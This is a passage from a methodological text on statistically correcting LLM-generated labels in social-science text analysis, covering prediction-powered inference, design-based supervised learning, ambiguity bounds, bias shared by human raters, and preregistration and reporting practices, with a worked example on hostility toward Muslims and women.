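A small random sample of human labels can correct a comparison without correcting every label. The researcher uses the sample to estimate how far the model's average is from the human average, then adjusts the result for the whole collection. Prediction-powered inference, one version of this method, estimates an average as

θ = (λ / U) Σ mᵢ + (1 / L) Σ (hᵢ − λmᵢ)

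Here m is the model's label and h is the human label, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. The first sum covers the U posts that only the model labelled, and the second covers the L posts that people also labelled. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and uses the model's labels fully when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

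The table shows the results to expect on average in the worked example if people label 500 randomly chosen posts about each group and λ is 1.

| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about women |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share, posts without human labels | 21.0% | 19.3% |
| Human share minus model's share, posts with both | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Corrected share | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The false gap disappears, but the result becomes less certain. The variance of each corrected share is the variance of the model's labels divided by 9,500, plus the variance of the differences between human and model labels divided by 500. The margin of error for the gap between the groups is therefore

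1.96 × √(0.166/9,500 + 0.038/500 + 0.156/9,500 + 0.055/500) = 0.029

The margin grows from 1.1 points to 2.9. Almost all of the new margin comes from the human sample, so labelling more posts with the model would barely reduce it. The model's labels are still useful, because 500 human labels per group alone would give a margin of 5.0 points. Matching the corrected margin with only human labels would take nearly 1,500 per group. Choosing the best λ, which is about 0.8 for both groups here, reduces the margin slightly, to 2.7 points.

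Each group needs its own correction. If the researcher pooled the 1,000 human labels and adjusted both shares by the same amount, the false gap of 1.7 points would remain.

Correcting the result only if a check finds unequal errors is also risky. A sample of 500 posts contains about 100 hostile ones, so the estimated difference between the two catch rates would be 8.3 points, with a margin of error of about 8.6. A significance test would miss this difference roughly half the time.

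### Regression and choosing which posts people read

Many studies use regression to allow for several factors at once, such as the platform and the date of each post. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends the correction to regression by replacing each label with

ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (hᵢ − gᵢ)

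Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other information about the post. R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that post for human labelling. Suppose people label 5% of the posts at random. If a person labels a post as hostile (1) and its prediction was 0, its corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.05) × (1 − 0) = 20. This value is meaningless as a label for one post, but it accounts for similar mistakes among the posts that nobody checked. The average of the corrected values is right, and so are regression estimates based on them, provided the collection is large enough.

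The researcher has to know π for every post, and it must always be above zero. Labels from an old dataset or from posts that someone happened to read don't qualify. The researcher can still deliberately sample some posts more often, such as those about a rarely mentioned group. The method applies when the label is the outcome in a regression. A label used as an explanatory variable, as in a study of whether hostile posts get more replies, needs a different correction.

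Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. They used 100 human labels per dataset and labeled the rest with Flan-UL2, an older open model. The table shows the results for estimating how common a category is, where the typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | 95% intervals that contain the truth, uncorrected | The same, corrected | Typical error, human labels only | Typical error, corrected |
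|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech (six categories) | 36% | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction made the intervals trustworthy even when the model was inaccurate, but such a model added almost nothing to the human labels. Accurate labels make the correction more precise, and more detailed labels may too. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can affect how precise the corrected regression is.

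Confidence-driven inference sends more of the difficult posts to people. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. They use the human labels collected so far to learn how well this confidence predicts errors, then give posts the model has probably mislabeled a higher chance of being labeled by people. The estimate divides each correction by the post's probability of selection, so the correction counts five times for a post with a 20% chance and 50 times for one with a 2% chance. In studies of politeness, stance and media bias, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%.

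### False positives and missed effects

A wider interval means fewer false positives but more missed effects. Suppose that 22% of the posts about women in the worked example are hostile, compared with 20% of those about Muslims. With 500 human labels per group, the corrected analysis would detect this gap only about 27% of the time. An analysis of the human labels alone would detect it 12% of the time, and the uncorrected analysis would show no gap in this case.

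Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they added human labels to the model's without correcting the estimate, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no difference produced a false positive. Confidence-driven inference lowered this rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

They suggest leaving the estimate uncorrected when missing an effect would be the worse mistake, as in some replication studies. This is risky when comparing targets. Uncorrected analyses miss fewer effects partly because their intervals are too narrow, which also makes them more likely to report differences that aren't real. Collecting more human labels reduces missed effects without this problem.

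Studies disagree about whether the model's labels are worth including. Baumann and colleagues found that using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the reference result than a small set of expert labels did. Design-based supervised learning did better on average but was less consistent across datasets.

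The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since an estimate can be closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of a significance threshold. The guarantees for these corrections also hold only for large samples. With 100 human labels and a rare category, the correction is estimated from a handful of labeling mistakes. Researchers can calculate the result both ways and compare the intervals, as long as they specify in advance which one is the main result.

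### When more than one label is defensible

All these corrections assume that each post has one true label, which a careful person could supply. Nakamura and colleagues argue instead that a codebook can leave several readings of a text equally defensible, and that treating one as the truth makes the result look more certain than it is.

They propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which show how far a result could move under different readings of the unclear texts. For a share, the lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a "no", and the upper bound counts every one as a "yes". Suppose a study has 100 posts about each of two groups:

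| | Clearly hostile | Ambiguous | Bounds on the hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 18 | 6 | 18% to 24% |
| Women | 15 | 8 | 15% to 23% |

The gap between Muslims and women could be anywhere from −5 points (18 − 23) to +9 points (24 − 15), so the data don't show which group receives more hostility. These extremes assume that every ambiguous post about one group is hostile and every ambiguous post about the other is not. If all 14 posts raised the same question, such as whether a certain kind of joke counts, one rule would decide them all, and the gap would be either 3 points or 1 point. The bounds are more useful when the posts are ambiguous for different reasons.

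On a rating scale, the bounds can quickly become too wide to be useful. If a tenth of the posts could have any score from −3 to +3, the bounds on the average would be 0.6 points apart. Limiting each post to the scores that a careful reader might give would narrow the bounds.

To calculate the bounds, people only need to decide which texts are ambiguous in a random sample. For the rest of the collection, disagreement among several models is a rough indicator of ambiguity, which the researcher corrects using the human sample, much as the methods above correct labels. Nakamura and colleagues advise people to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reading, because missing an ambiguous text makes the bounds too narrow.

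They applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages to be ambiguous even with a revised codebook. Both the uncorrected analysis and design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates for the full set of 4,525 passages. The bounds were much wider, and different defensible readings could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between countries.

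Supporters of the corrections can reply that a researcher is free to define the true label, for example as the label that a given expert procedure would assign or the average rating from a specified population. The target is then clear, and the average is defined even when people disagree about a post. But the conclusion then holds only for that procedure or population. If a study makes the general claim that posts about one group are more hostile, and the answer depends on how people read the unclear posts, the bounds show readers this dependence, which a corrected estimate leaves out.

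### Human labels that share the bias

None of the corrections can remove a bias that is also in the human labels. They replace the model's average with an estimate of the human average, so if the human labellers also overlook hostility towards women, the corrected result will still understate it.

Suppose the human raters in the worked example recognise every hostile post about Muslims but miss a tenth of those about women. They would mark 20% of the posts about Muslims and 18% of the posts about women as hostile. The correction would increase the false gap from 1.7 points to 2.0, and more labels from the same raters would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

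Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested how much this matters on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They estimated how the chance of a personal attack depended on whether the writer was logged in. The reference value, based on a separate panel of online workers, was −1.42 on the logistic regression scale. Using the model's labels alone gave an error of 0.39. Correcting them with the majority label from two human panels still left an error of 0.33, and none of the 95% intervals contained the reference value. A majority vote doesn't help when raters make the same mistakes on difficult comments.

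Their remedy is to have an expert review a random part of the human-labelled sample. Comments on which the two raters disagree are more likely to be selected. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the raters' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. This reduced the error to 0.01. The expert also has to review some comments on which the raters agree, because mistakes they share would otherwise go undetected.

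The "expert" label was the reference value in this test, so it could not be wrong. A real expert can share the raters' bias, and Chew and Williams show that this bias then carries over to the result. Detecting it requires evidence other than the labels. A researcher can run the identity-swap test on people or, where a post still makes sense without the target's name, hide the name from the expert.

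### What to fix in advance and what to report

Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, normally makes it harder to search for a desired result. It is less effective when the texts and the model already exist, because researchers can try many prompts first and preregister the one that gave the result they wanted.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest preregistering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two questions where the true effect was zero, using 20 models and 11 set-ups. One question was how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In about 73% of cases where a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next.

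A shift of only three percentage points counted as a false result. In a sample of 100, an effect would have to be larger than that to be significant, so the exact figure may not apply to published findings. The method mainly protects against choosing a prompt to fit the result, and it doesn't help if successive models share a bias.

Waiting for a new model is not always practical, but every study can settle the main decisions before the full run.

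| Fix before labelling | Report with the results |
|---|---|
| The codebook, the target and whose judgement the label records | The full codebook and how it changed during the pilot |
| The model, or the rule for choosing one | The exact version, the dates of the run and every model tried |
| The prompt, scale, temperature and number of runs | Every prompt tried, and the result under each planned alternative |
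| How to handle refusals and invalid answers | Their number for each target |
| The size of the human sample and each post's chance of selection | Who the raters were, how far they agreed, and their individual labels where privacy allows |
| The comparison, the correction and the main result | The uncorrected, corrected and human-only estimates, with intervals |

Recording the model version matters because companies can change hosted models without notice. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that it can be hard to regain access to an older model even when its version was recorded. Saving the model's raw answers at least lets others repeat the analysis.

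Reports should also give the error separately for every target in the comparison. For yes-or-no labels, this means the catch rate and the false alarm rate, each with an interval and the number of human labels used to estimate it. For ratings, this means the average of the model's score minus the human score.
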